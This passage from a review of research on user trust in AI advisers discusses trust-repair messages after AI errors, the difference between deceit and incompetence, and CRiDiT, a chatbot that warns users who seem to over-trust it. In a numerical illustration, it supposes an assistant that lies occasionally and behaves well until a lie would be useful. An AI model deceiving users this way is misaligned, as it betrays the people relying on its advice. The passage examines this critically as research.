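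The final ratings were not obviously more accurate either. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule with the usual starting values, expected accuracy would fall slightly for someone who saw one error, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.69 in the third, but these participants' trust rose. Han and Ko suggest that participants may simply have become more comfortable with the format. The study included only one wrong recommendation and didn't measure decisions, so it can't show whether people became better at recognising bad advice.

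Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared messages meant to repair trust after an AI makes mistakes. Their 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some of these were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and others were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the kakapo. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement that the model had been updated, or no message.

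The update announcement worked best and raised trust above its original level. The apology came next, followed by the promise and no-message groups, and denial did worst. The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so the differences in trust reflect the messages.

Users should trust an assistant more if it has improved, and a true announcement of an update gives them a reason to discount its old errors. But the AI improved for every group in this experiment, so the results do not show whether the announcement would have raised trust in an AI that was still making mistakes. If it would, a company could restore trust by announcing an update without fixing the AI. Explaining an error afterward carries a similar risk, because users may be no better able to check that explanation than the one that misled them.

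Even without feedback, participants could notice the changes in accuracy when the AI identified familiar things. When it started to misidentify these, they also relied on it less for unfamiliar ones. The woman on warfarin could likewise ask her assistant about things she already knows, but this would help her only if its accuracy on those subjects resembled its accuracy on drugs.

### Deceit and incompetence

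An error may do more lasting damage if the user learns that someone intended it. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied this between people with a repeated trust game, in which one player decides whether to pass money to another, the sum grows, and the second player decides how much to return. Trust harmed by selfish behaviour recovered after a consistent run of trustworthy behaviour. When the selfish player had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour.

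The study compared selfishness with and without a lie, so it does not directly show how people react to incompetence. But people have good reason to react differently to incompetence than to deceit, because an incompetent adviser makes mistakes whether or not they are useful to anyone, while a deceitful one can behave well until a lie would be useful.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a faulty assistant has been fixed, and assumes that a fixed one would always be right. If the unfixed assistant makes random errors in 30% of its answers, ten right answers in a row raise the probability that it was fixed to 97%. If it instead lies in only 2% of routine answers, the same ten answers raise the probability to just 55%. The user's continued distrust after discovering deceit would then be reasonable, even though it would look as if trust repair had failed.

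Han and Ko cite research on trust between people suggesting that explaining the cause can repair trust after a failure of competence, while a failure of integrity needs a different response. They treat AI errors as failures of competence. Neither their experiment nor the one by Pareek and colleagues varied whether the error seemed deliberate, so neither tested whether this distinction applies to AI. Danry and colleagues deceived their participants but told them only at the end. A direct test would show all participants the same wrong answer, tell half of them it was a malfunction and the other half it was sabotage, and then track their trust over the same series of right answers.

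### Monitoring trust during use

A system could try to detect when a user trusts it too much, and warn them only then. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested this idea with a chatbot that 15 people used for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The chatbot keeps two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether they accept each answer but also from their ratings. The other estimates how trustworthy the system is. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set amount, the screen shows a warning to check the output carefully.

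In the 144 recorded steps, estimated trust did not change in 21 of the 26 cases of apparent over-trust where users received only a warning. Users did not necessarily ignore the warning, because someone who checked an answer carefully and then accepted it might produce the same score. Estimated trust also stayed the same in 19 of 29 steps where the scores roughly matched and the design called for no warning.

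The system's score was lowered on 25 occasions, usually because of a deliberately introduced fault, and estimated trust stayed the same after 16 of them. Correcting a faulty answer narrowed the gap between trust and score in all six cases of over-trust, but it did so by raising the score, and in three of those cases the user's trust rose too. Corrections may well be useful, since a corrected answer can no longer mislead anyone, but these results don't show that users became better at spotting errors.

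The scores are also uncertain. A hidden human operator decided when to introduce faults and corrections and how much they should count, using formulas that Ding and colleagues chose by judgement. The system's score started at 0.925, taken from a general knowledge test, while users' scores started between 0.54 and 0.75. Every user therefore appeared to trust the system too little before asking it anything.

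The records can show how the scores changed at each step but not why. The operator often intervened when something already seemed wrong, and 8 of the 21 interventions followed a recent drop in the user's estimated trust. Ding and colleagues propose automating the operator's work and randomising the type and timing of interventions.
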